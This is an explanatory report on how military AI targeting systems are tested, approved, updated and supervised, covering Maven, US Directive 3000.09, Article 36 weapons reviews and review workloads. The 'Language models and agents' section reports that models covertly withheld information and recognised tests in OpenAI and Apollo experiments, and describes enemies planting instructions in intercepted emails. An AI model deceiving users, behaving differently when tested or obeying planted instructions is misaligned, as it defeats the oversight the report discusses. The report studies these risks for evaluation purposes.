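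Testers can run an image model on recorded scenes quickly, but they must not count every frame as a separate trial. Three thousand video frames from one flight over one valley show the same few vehicles in the same light, so they are much closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### When the trials do not resemble the war

The formula is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of later use. Suppose a model never fails in clear weather but fails half the time in snow. It will pass any number of trials in clear weather. If a tenth of its later use is in snow and the rest in clear weather, its real failure rate is 5%, five times the 1% that 299 trials without a failure seemed to rule out. Running 2,995 trials in clear weather would not reveal the problem and would make testers more confident in the wrong failure rate.

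Camouflage causes the same kind of errors as weather, but an enemy chooses it. In a test, perhaps one scene in 1,000 might include a particular arrangement of netting and branches that hides a launcher from the model. An enemy who discovers this will put the same arrangement on every launcher. The failure rate then rises from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change to the model, and no one can predict from prewar statistics when this will happen.

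The public accuracy figures for Maven are limited, but they show how much conditions matter. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, crediting Defense One, reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types a week into combat trials that began around the end of 2017. The figure of about 60% often cited for Maven comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg report on the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

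The 2017 and 2024 figures cover different objects and probably different kinds of imagery, so they don't show that Maven got worse. Neither comes with a false alarm rate or a number of images, so outsiders can't check them. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer figure, although ARI cites press reports that American forces used Maven in the war with Iran. The snow result is probably the most useful, because an officer who knew only the 60% figure would have expected at least twice the accuracy that Maven delivered in snow.

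### Language models and agents

An image model that looks for launchers has few possible answers, and testers can mark each one right or wrong. A language model that summarises intelligence reports can take in and produce any text. Two different summaries may both be good, while a third that is just as fluent leaves out the sentence identifying a building as a clinic. Testers therefore need people or other models to grade the answers, and these graders also make mistakes. Testers also have to repeat each question, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

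An enemy can also create inputs to manipulate the model. If the model reads intercepted emails, an enemy can write one that contains instructions for the model, and some models will follow them. Testers can try a few thousand such messages, but they can't list every message an enemy might write.

Agents are even harder to test. An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps, such as searching databases, running programs and sending requests, each of which depends on the one before. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a task of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time, and a task of 50 steps about 61%. A test also has to simulate the databases and networks the agent acts on, and any difference from the real ones can change what the agent does.

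Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that examines AI models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments on covert actions, such as a model deliberately withholding relevant information from its user. Training against this behaviour cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the amount of this reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test.

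None of those experiments involved weapons, and a simple image classifier has no comparable ability to reason about its situation. But for an agent in a headquarters, the result undermines the assumption behind every trial count in the table that the system will behave the same way after testing. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests hard to distinguish from real work, for instance by replaying records of past operations.

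### American test rules and the office behind them

*DoD Manual 5000.101* focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. That exclusion covers commercial language models such as Claude, which was used inside Maven during the Iran war, according to press reports cited by ARI. Other Pentagon guidance may still apply to Claude. For developmental testing, the department has issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, for autonomous systems, the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025). But the Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools it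 needs are still emerging.

For the systems it does cover, the manual requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding, with criteria set in advance for when to test again. It also requires that testers have access to the supplier's training data. Testers must support automated alerts and ways to return to an earlier version if a fielded system starts performing badly.

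The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created this office in 1983, after scandals over weapons including the M16 rifle, and made it independent of the programmes it judges. The army, navy and air force run their own operational tests, but programmes on the office's oversight list need its approval for their test plans and for any exception to the manual.

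In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. To justify the cuts, his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems. According to the memorandum, the reorganization would also save more than $300 million a year.

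Accounts differ on how large the office was before the cuts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) counted 94 employees. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists authorised civilian posts totalling 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office has regained some of the lost posts. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives a starting figure of 126, citing another part of the GAO report.

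The auditors found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Its list of programmes shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon had ended all work for the office by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data.

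Most of this evidence is testimony from people who had lost colleagues and taken on more work, so it is better evidence of strain than of harm to any particular weapon. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But second opinions may matter more for AI than for most equipment. A test plan that leaves out testing in snow looks complete to a hurried programme office, and an outside reviewer with enough time is most likely to notice the gap.

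Oversight of fast-track programmes is a particular gap. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, according to the congressional letter. Staff told the auditors they feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The letter also criticises the office for removing all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. These were one of the few places where outsiders could read about a weapon's test failures.

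### Certification before a contract

ARI wants Congress to move some of this scrutiny earlier. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A compulsory model card would record gaps in the training data, the conditions in which the model was validated, its known failure modes, and the uses for which it was not certified. *DoD Manual 5000.101* already calls for model cards in test plans, so the proposal would mainly make them a legal requirement and require them sooner. The Pentagon can refuse a system most easily before paying for it because, as ARI points out, a programme later acquires supporters and units come to depend on it.

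Certification this early can be only partial, because a supplier without a contract often has no classified imagery and no access to the weapon or headquarters software that will contain its model. Nobody can yet test the integrated system or the crew. The explainability standard could become a formality if Congress wrote it loosely enough for large learned models to pass. Small firms might also struggle to pay for trials with no expected income, unless the government provided the test data and the range.

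Who certifies a system also matters. If suppliers certify their own systems, a certificate could make commanders less careful, much as the label "extensively tested" alone swayed the West Point cadets. The Pentagon will need more testers if it does the certifying itself.

### Testing in use, and the cost of delay

Supporters of rapid fielding make the serious argument that long tests prolong the current way of working, in which tired analysts also mistake lorries for launchers. If such mistakes kill ten civilians a month and a new system would reduce this to six, six months of extra testing would mean 24 more deaths. The case for speed can be even stronger for a system that protects troops from incoming missiles. The Pentagon's leaders accept this reasoning in general terms, and ARI, which opposes them on much else, quotes Hegseth's call for adopting AI at "wartime speed".

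The war also provides evidence that no test range can, because testers encounter the enemy's real camouflage and jamming only in combat. Since the enemy keeps adapting, the results of a 300-day trial may be out of date by the time it ends.

But this calculation assumes that the new system is better. If it instead raised monthly deaths from ten to fourteen, six months of early use would cause 24 additional deaths, as many as the delay caused in the first case. The force needs some testing to know whether the system is better or worse. The deaths would also fall on different people, because civilians near a target carry much of the risk of a wrong recommendation, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that risk in exchange for speed.

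Errors are also hard to detect in combat. After a strike, a force may never learn that the vehicle the model identified as a launcher was a lorry, and the log has no entry for a launcher the model missed. A unit could therefore use a bad system for months without noticing its mistakes.

As a middle course, a force can run the new system alongside analysts who keep working as before. Nobody acts on the system's recommendations, so a wrong one kills no one. Testers then compare the two sets of results, using real data from the war, and investigate the disagreements. They still have to find out which result was right in each case, and they learn little about how crews would behave if they relied on the system. The force could next use the system to suggest where analysts should look, and let it influence strikes only after that had gone well.

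Testing could also be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an earlier report under the same title, found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could speed up its purchases by copying more of their practices. According to the congressional letter, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026. CNAS proposes changing the safety rules for test ranges because a drone that fails, unlike a piloted aircraft, has no crew on board to endanger. Changes like these would shorten the delay without skipping tests that protect civilians and soldiers.

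## Approving a system, and approving it again when it changes

Even after a system tests well, an official must decide whether a model that finds 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other objects for launchers is good enough for a particular job, and a lawyer must decide whether using it for that job is lawful. With older weapons, they could usually decide once, before the weapon entered service, and look again when the manufacturer released a new model years later. A learned system may change several times a year, so it is harder to say what an approval covers and when it lapses.

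### Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The weapon must also pass the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing procedures.

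Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures, and lawyers must have finished their review. A monitoring regime must also be in place to catch changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon. The officials also have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, so the directive provides for changes to the approved version.

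"Fielding" covers any operational use, even of a weapon that is officially a prototype. A fast-track programme therefore can't avoid the signatures by calling its weapon experimental if troops are using it in operations.

Many weapons do not need the senior review at all:

| Exempt system | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which its owner intends it to work autonomously | A munition that pursues a vehicle its operator chose |
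| Local defence of a staffed base or crewed vehicle or ship | An operator supervises, and the weapon fires at objects, not people, to stop a sudden or massed attack | An automatic gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship |
| Defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | An operator supervises, and the weapon fires at objects | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | It meets the separate rules on non-lethal weapons | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

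Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The exemption for local defence is based on the idea that shooting at incoming missiles is fairly safe. But Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for it, even though that mode contributed to the deaths of three friendly aircrew in 2003.

The word "intended" in the semi-autonomous exemption also leaves room for interpretation. Hardware that could select its own targets can escape the review if its owner intends to use it only on targets an operator has picked. Under the directive, combatant commanders therefore must not let anyone use or modify an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without the senior approval. These commanders are the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as space. For example, a brigade commander whose drones keep losing their links because of jamming can't let them start choosing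 targets without that approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or specify how long a waiver lasts. A system with a waiver still needs realistic testing and a legal review, because other parts of the directive require them.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used this process. In July 2026 Just Security concluded from the directive that the US military did not then authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knew of no reports to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon. An official came close to making one in a Bloomberg report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike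 targets". According to the same report, unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". If it does, many more weapons will need the three signatures, unless the Pentagon changes the rule first.

### The overdue rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed in early September. After the update, the Pentagon is to review the text every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update, and no newer version appears to have become public by 4 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a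 classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret. For now, outsiders can check a weapon's approval only against the 2023 version.

The memorandum gives little detail about who should approve what. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for an update consistent with its wider policy, which includes rigorous testing and removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon could claim to satisfy this by keeping the three signatures or by delegating them to a lower-ranking official. A yearly review would help keep the definitions current, but it can't replace the approval of individual versions, because a commercial model such as Claude Opus, if updated every ten weeks, would go through about five versions between reviews.

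The organisations around the directive are changing faster than its text. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project will also try a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines. A Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. The people who test drones would then work closely with those who fly them, so faults should be corrected sooner. But a command created to field autonomous weapons would also judge whether they are ready.

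### Weapons reviews under international law

The three-signature requirement is American, but most countries have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and the Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new purchases.

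The reviewing lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether a force can direct it at a military target. For a bomb, the answer to the last question depends mostly on how far from the aiming point it lands. For a weapon that recognises its own targets, it also depends on what the weapon mistakes for a target, so the lawyers need the testers' error rates for the conditions in which the force plans to use it. They may conclude that a launcher-hunting drone is lawful over empty farmland but not over a town, a restriction that helps only if the commander is told about it when the drone is delivered.

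Article 36 sets no procedure or deadline and doesn't oblige states to publish their findings. An outsider usually can't tell whether a government has reviewed a particular system, let alone which version.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, which recommend targets but do not fire weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* that it should, because such systems shape decisions about attacks. The protocol does not define "means of warfare", so its wording does not rule out her reading. On a narrower reading, the term covers only the object that causes the damage and the equipment that launches it. This fits past practice, since states have not normally submitted maps and intelligence databases for weapons review, although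 intelligence has always shaped attacks.

*A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland, suggests a way to draw the line. It concentrates on the legally regulated functions that a machine performs. Copeland developed this approach for weapons, but it can also help to sort software. A program that displays a map performs no such function, but one that labels a lorry as a missile launcher performs part of the task of distinguishing military targets from civilian objects, even if an officer confirms the label afterwards.

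The narrow reading has a practical advantage, because military lawyers are scarce and the Pentagon alone has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Reviewing all of them would take time away from the few that matter most. But a force could limit reviews to software that nominates people or objects for attack, which a commander with ninety seconds to decide can't review herself. It could adopt this limit as policy without waiting for lawyers to agree on the treaty.

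### Britain, Australia and the talks in Geneva

Britain has set its requirements through policy. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, applies to AI across the armed forces, not just weapons. Each main defence organisation must have a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI. Project teams must manage risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. Software that recommends targets to a British commander therefore falls under these rules, whatever lawyers conclude about Article 36. The American directive normally does not cover such software.

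Australia issued a policy on military AI in March 2026. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, it had already described its control over such weapons as a series of stages. These run from the law and the weapon's design, through testing, training and the limits set for a mission, to an evaluation after the action. This approach gives more people the chance to stop a bad weapon than two rounds of signatures do, but each may assume that someone earlier has checked the model. Britain and Australia are both parties to the protocol, so they must also review weapons they acquire from an ally. Their lawyers can use the ally's test data if the ally and its supplier are willing to share it.

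No treaty sets out how states should approve autonomous weapons, and one is unlikely before 2028, because the United Nations expert group's two-year mandate, received in November 2026, does not include negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement, and could do so again in two years.

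The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called November's review conference a missed opportunity, Anews reports. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could change approval considerably, because a state would have to show that it can foresee how a learned model will behave, and presumably show this again after the model is retrained.

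### When an approval stops applying

An approval under the American directive has no expiry date. It lasts until the weapon differs so substantially from the one officials approved that it falls "outside the scope" of their decision. The directive lists five things that can change enough to cause this: the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. The weapon then needs both senior reviews again.

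Whether a change requires a new approval therefore depends largely on how officials described the scope of the original one. If they approved a drone for attacking two named types of wheeled launcher on open ground by day, sending it into a town clearly requires a new decision. If they approved it for attacking "military vehicles", arguably neither sending it into a town nor most retraining does. A vague approval thus remains valid for longer than a precise one, although the evidence behind it is no better.

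Four of the five items can change while the software stays the same. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress an example in March 2024. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the rate was about 6%. A rule that requires new approval only after a software update would not have required one here.

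The directive also requires tests after any later change, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "attacking", and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. This is a sensible way to examine software written as rules, but it can miss changes in a retrained model, which can go through the same states as before and attack a different target.

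The table applies this to the hypothetical model that searches drone video for missile launchers. The responses are suggestions and do not come from the directive.

| Alteration | What may change | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the model's internal numbers) after retraining on similar images | Which vehicles the model gets wrong | Compare old and new versions on recorded scenes |
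| New training data, such as snow scenes | Better results in snow, perhaps worse ones on summer farmland | Test fully in snow and recheck the old conditions |
| Another firm's model behind the same screen | Almost everything, including what a score of 0.94 means | Treat it as a new system |
| New theatre, same software | The share of real targets, the local lorries, the enemy's camouflage | Run a local trial; seek new approval if the theatre is outside the scope |
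| Lower alert threshold | More launchers found, more false alarms | Recalculate how many flags are right and tell the users |
| New radio software | Usually nothing about target recognition | Test the radio and its connections to the rest of the system |

Replacing the model is probably the easiest change for a commander to miss, because the map and buttons on her screen stay the same. Changing a threshold in a settings menu can matter almost as much. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects with 500 real targets, about 32% of the flags were right. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate from 95% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the system would flag 485 targets and 1,990 other objects, and only about 20% of its flags would be right.

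### What different triggers cost

A force could demand a full retest after every change. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the supplier updates its model every two weeks, testing that one system would take 77,870 trials a year. At ten trials a day each, 22 test teams would be busy all year.

Full retests also become less reliable when a supplier can keep resubmitting. A version with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use has about a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. If the supplier submits 26 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. A pass after a run of failures should therefore count for less than a pass on the first attempt.

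The simplest way to decide whether a changed system needs new approval is to ask someone whether the change is substantial. The supplier and the programme office know the most about the change, but both usually want the update to go ahead. Counting the altered weights would be more objective but wouldn't help much, because retraining can change nearly all of them with little effect on the model's outputs, or change only a few and leave the model unable to detect camouflage netting.

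Comparing the old and new versions' answers works better. Testers keep a large set of recorded scenes that the supplier has never seen, and run both versions on all of them. If the versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 scenes, analysts can examine those 100 to see what the update changed. At that rate, 26 updates a year would mean examining 2,600 scenes. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, or a problem in conditions missing from the set. The set also becomes less useful over time, because a supplier that learns which updates passed can gradually tune its model to the test without seeing the scenes. Testers therefore have to keep adding new ones.

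An updated system should be compared with the last version that passed a full test, as well as with the version it replaces. Suppose the rule allows each update to lower the detection rate by up to half a percentage point. After 26 updates, the rate could have fallen from 95% to 82% without any update breaking the rule.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A force could approve updates to its launcher model in the same way. Retraining on fresh images of the same launchers might be covered if the comparison shows no loss of performance, while adding a new type of target would always require a new decision. The model would still need unplanned updates because the enemy will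 act in ways the force did not predict, and those updates would have to go back to the approving official.

### Version records, expiry dates and rollback

A force can't apply any of these triggers unless it knows which version each unit is running. Its records should identify the exact weights, the training data, the alert threshold, any standing instructions to a language model, and the tests that this combination passed. Otherwise, investigators looking into a wrongful strike might be unable to reproduce what the commander saw. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a useful precedent, the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Those rules cover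 AI that helps to write software, but targeting models need the same sort of record.

Records are harder to keep when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, because it could install a new version under the old name. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

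An approval can also have an expiry date, so that someone has to review the system again even if its software hasn't changed. The right interval depends on how fast conditions change. Ninety days might suit a quiet border, but would have been far too long for Excalibur. Short approvals have to be renewed more often, though, and a renewal that falls due during heavy fighting will probably be signed without much thought.

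Whoever renews an approval needs to know how the system has performed in the field, and some programmes may not have that information. According to KJZZ, GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects for a report in October 2026. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines is poorly placed to find out, because as of February it had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

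If an update causes problems, a unit can roll back to the previous version, provided it has kept that version installed and practised the switch. But rolling back can be unsafe, because the update may have fixed a weakness that the enemy has since learned to exploit. Commanders therefore also need a plan for working without the system's recommendations.

Updating one unit before the others can help reveal new errors. If the new version has begun to mistake a certain type of lorry for a launcher, a neighbouring unit still running the old version may notice that the two versions disagree.

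### Pressure from the war in Ukraine

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine was at its most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerged. A software update can sometimes restore a system just as quickly. After Russia tried to jam Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces rely on, its operator, SpaceX, fixed the problem with a software update by the next day. Dave Tremper, then a senior Pentagon official for electronic warfare, cited this at a 2022 conference because he thought the American military could not have moved nearly as fast. A six-month approval process would be too slow to be useful in such a contest.

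Both examples concern navigation and communications, where an update doesn't normally affect what a weapon attacks. If engineers keep the radio software separate from the target-recognition model, they can update the radio software overnight without reopening the model's approval. This separation alone would give forces much of the speed they want.

Jamming also pushes designers to give weapons more autonomy, because operators can't direct a drone that has lost its link. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight after losing the signal. According to Just Security, their onboard vision could also identify and prioritise targets, though operators still selected the final target groups. Under the American directive, an update that let such drones pick their own targets whenever the link failed would turn a semi-autonomous weapon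 into an autonomous one. The weapon would then need senior approval before development and again before fielding, even if the engineers saw the update as one more fix for jamming.

Ukraine is willing to update quickly partly because it is fighting an invasion. A country in that position may reasonably accept a barely tested version if the alternative is no working drones. An army preparing for a possible war can test beforehand and build the recorded scenes and version records that make later updates quicker to approve.

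### The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up Pentagon approval of systems that detect drones and bring them down. A Pentagon release, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets out the main rules. Once a safety review has covered a weapon in a particular set-up and role, the army, navy and air force may not do another "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. When testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk, officials can give interim, conditional or time-limited approval. If an official hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the unit that made it notifies the secretary's office. The memorandum doesn't change the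 rules on when troops may use the equipment.

Commanders can also use each other's approvals. When another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, test result or safety measure, officials must use the existing paperwork to speed up their own decision, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A joint task force, JIATF-401, keeps the technical data and hazard assessments in one place.

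There is a good case for much of this. If the army has shown that a jammer is safe at one base, and the air force wants the same jammer for the same use at a similar base, a second safety review delays protection and adds little information. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, and an official who delays a request does not usually bear the consequences of an attack. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes the task force's spokesman as saying that the memorandum works by "treating administrative delay as risk". Delay is a risk, and older procedures often ignored it. A ten-day legal review would fit within a two-week update cycle.

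But the safety rule depends on what counts as a "material change", which the release does not define. Engineers can list a jammer's frequencies and power and check whether any have changed. A system that uses a learned model to distinguish drones from light aircraft is harder to judge. After retraining, it could have the same hardware, purpose and name but start to mistake a certain kind of aircraft for a drone. An official who hadn't seen the two versions compared might conclude in good faith that nothing material had changed. The ten-day limit doesn't solve this, because it gives lawyers enough time to read test results only if someone else has already run the tests.

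The memorandum also makes it easier to approve a request than to deny it. Anyone who denies a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, whose job includes removing barriers to fielding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon's release mentions no similar explanation for approvals. The corrected version also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, whereas the earlier text named a deputy general counsel. This may just be tidying up, since the General Counsel still gets the reviews, but the Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

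These rules are easier to defend for counter-drone equipment than they would be for weapons that strike vehicles or people. Much of this equipment protects a fixed place against machines, and some of it, such as passive sensors, does no harm by itself. If the Pentagon extends the approach to other weapons, it should at least require as much of officials who approve a system as of those who refuse one. An approving official could sign a one-page statement listing the version, conditions of use, test evidence and expiry date. The next official could then compare an update with this statement when deciding whether the change is material.

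## Supervising a system during an operation

Once officials have approved a system for a job, a commander has to make sure it does only that job, at a particular time and place. She can have someone approve each action, have someone watch and step in when necessary, or set limits before the operation begins. Most operations combine these methods. For example, a headquarters might let software sort drone video unattended but require an officer to approve each strike.

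Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose giving systems more latitude to gather and classify data, but having a person evaluate and approve each target and each attack. This is a sensible default, but software that sorts data also affects which targets a person sees. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the system filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single best target. Even a careful officer can't then choose a better target, because the system hasn't shown any others.

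### Approving each action

In an arrangement often called "human in the loop", a person must approve each action before the system takes it. She needs to know what the sensors detected and when, what else the object might be, who is nearby, what the weapon would do to them, and how often the system makes errors in these conditions. Opening the original video and checking a second source can take several minutes, and sending a drone for another look can take an hour.

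Annett and Giordano write in *Losing the Loop* that human judgment remains "active, visible, and attributable" when software only analyses and recommends. An approval is always attributable because the log shows who gave it, but the approver exercises active judgment only if they have enough time and information to refuse.

### Watching with the power to stop

A supervisor who is "on the loop" lets the system act and intervenes when something looks wrong. She needs to know what normal behaviour looks like, what the system is about to do, and how long she has to stop it. Intervening may take only seconds, but she has to be watching at the right moment.

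Suppose a commander watches 20 drones in turn, for six seconds each, so she returns to each drone every two minutes. A drone strikes 30 seconds after choosing its target, and nobody can abort the attack in the last ten seconds. That leaves her 20 seconds to stop it, and there is only about a one in six chance that she will turn to that drone in that time. An alarm whenever a drone chooses a target would help, unless several go off at once. Annett and Giordano ask for warnings that are noticeable and early enough for a person to respond before any harm occurs.

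Watching a system works better for actions that are slow or easy to reverse, such as moving a surveillance drone. If an attack takes 30 seconds, a person with the authority to stop it may seldom have time to do so.

### Setting limits beforehand

A commander can also decide in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long, and against which types of target. For example, she might send a drone to attack one type of radar in a ten-kilometre square of sea for 40 minutes. She then spends no time on each target during the operation, but the planning may take hours or days. She has to know how reliably the weapon recognises that radar, whether it stays inside its boundaries, and which ships will be in the area during those 40 minutes.

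A commander still has to supervise the weapon after launching it. Mission command, the model that Hepworth and colleagues want to adapt to machines, has four functions: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. Limits on the weapon provide the rules and constraints, but someone still has to monitor progress, for example to notice when a passenger ferry changes course towards the area of operation.

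### How much time reviewers have

Suppose a headquarters has to decide on 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours. One reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each recommendation. Ten reviewers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes for each one.

| Tempo | One reviewer | Ten reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions in 24 hours (illustration) | 86 seconds each | about 14 minutes each |
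| 500 decisions in a busy three hours (illustration) | about 22 seconds each | under 4 minutes each |
| 2,000 decisions in 96 hours (American tempo against Iran) | just under 3 minutes each | about 29 minutes each |

The last row uses a figure from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he stated that the US military had used AI to help fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That averages about three minutes per target, but the average doesn't show how long reviewers actually had. Staffs usually choose many targets before a war starts, and several headquarters may have shared the work, so reviewers may have had longer. However, the figure counts only strikes, and reviewers may also have spent time on recommendations they rejected.

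Adding reviewers allows more time for each recommendation, but keeping one post filled around the clock takes three people on eight-hour shifts, so ten posts need at least 30 people. Reviewers also have less time than the daily average during busy periods. If half the day's 1,000 recommendations arrive within three hours, even ten reviewers have less than four minutes for each.

Armed forces want this software partly because they are short of people. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software can go through that information, but it then produces more recommendations for people to check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human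 approval may not be enough to guarantee control over such decisions.

### How many errors get through

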